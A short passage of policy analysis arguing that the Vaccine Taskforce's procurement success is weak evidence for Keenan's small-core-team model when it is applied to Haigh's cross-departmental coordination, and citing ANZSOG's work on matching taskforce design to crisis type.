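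Keenan recommended a small core team that draws on officials already working on the problem, and someone whose job is to find out how it looks from outside. This is sensible advice for coordinating departments, but the Vaccine Taskforce's record is poor evidence that it will work. The taskforce chose and bought a few products from a few companies, while Haigh's teams must get many departments and local authorities to act together. ANZSOG's *Taskforces* (2025) summarises a comparison of expert advice in the financial crisis and the pandemic, which similarly concluded that governments have to fit the form of a taskforce to the type of crisis.
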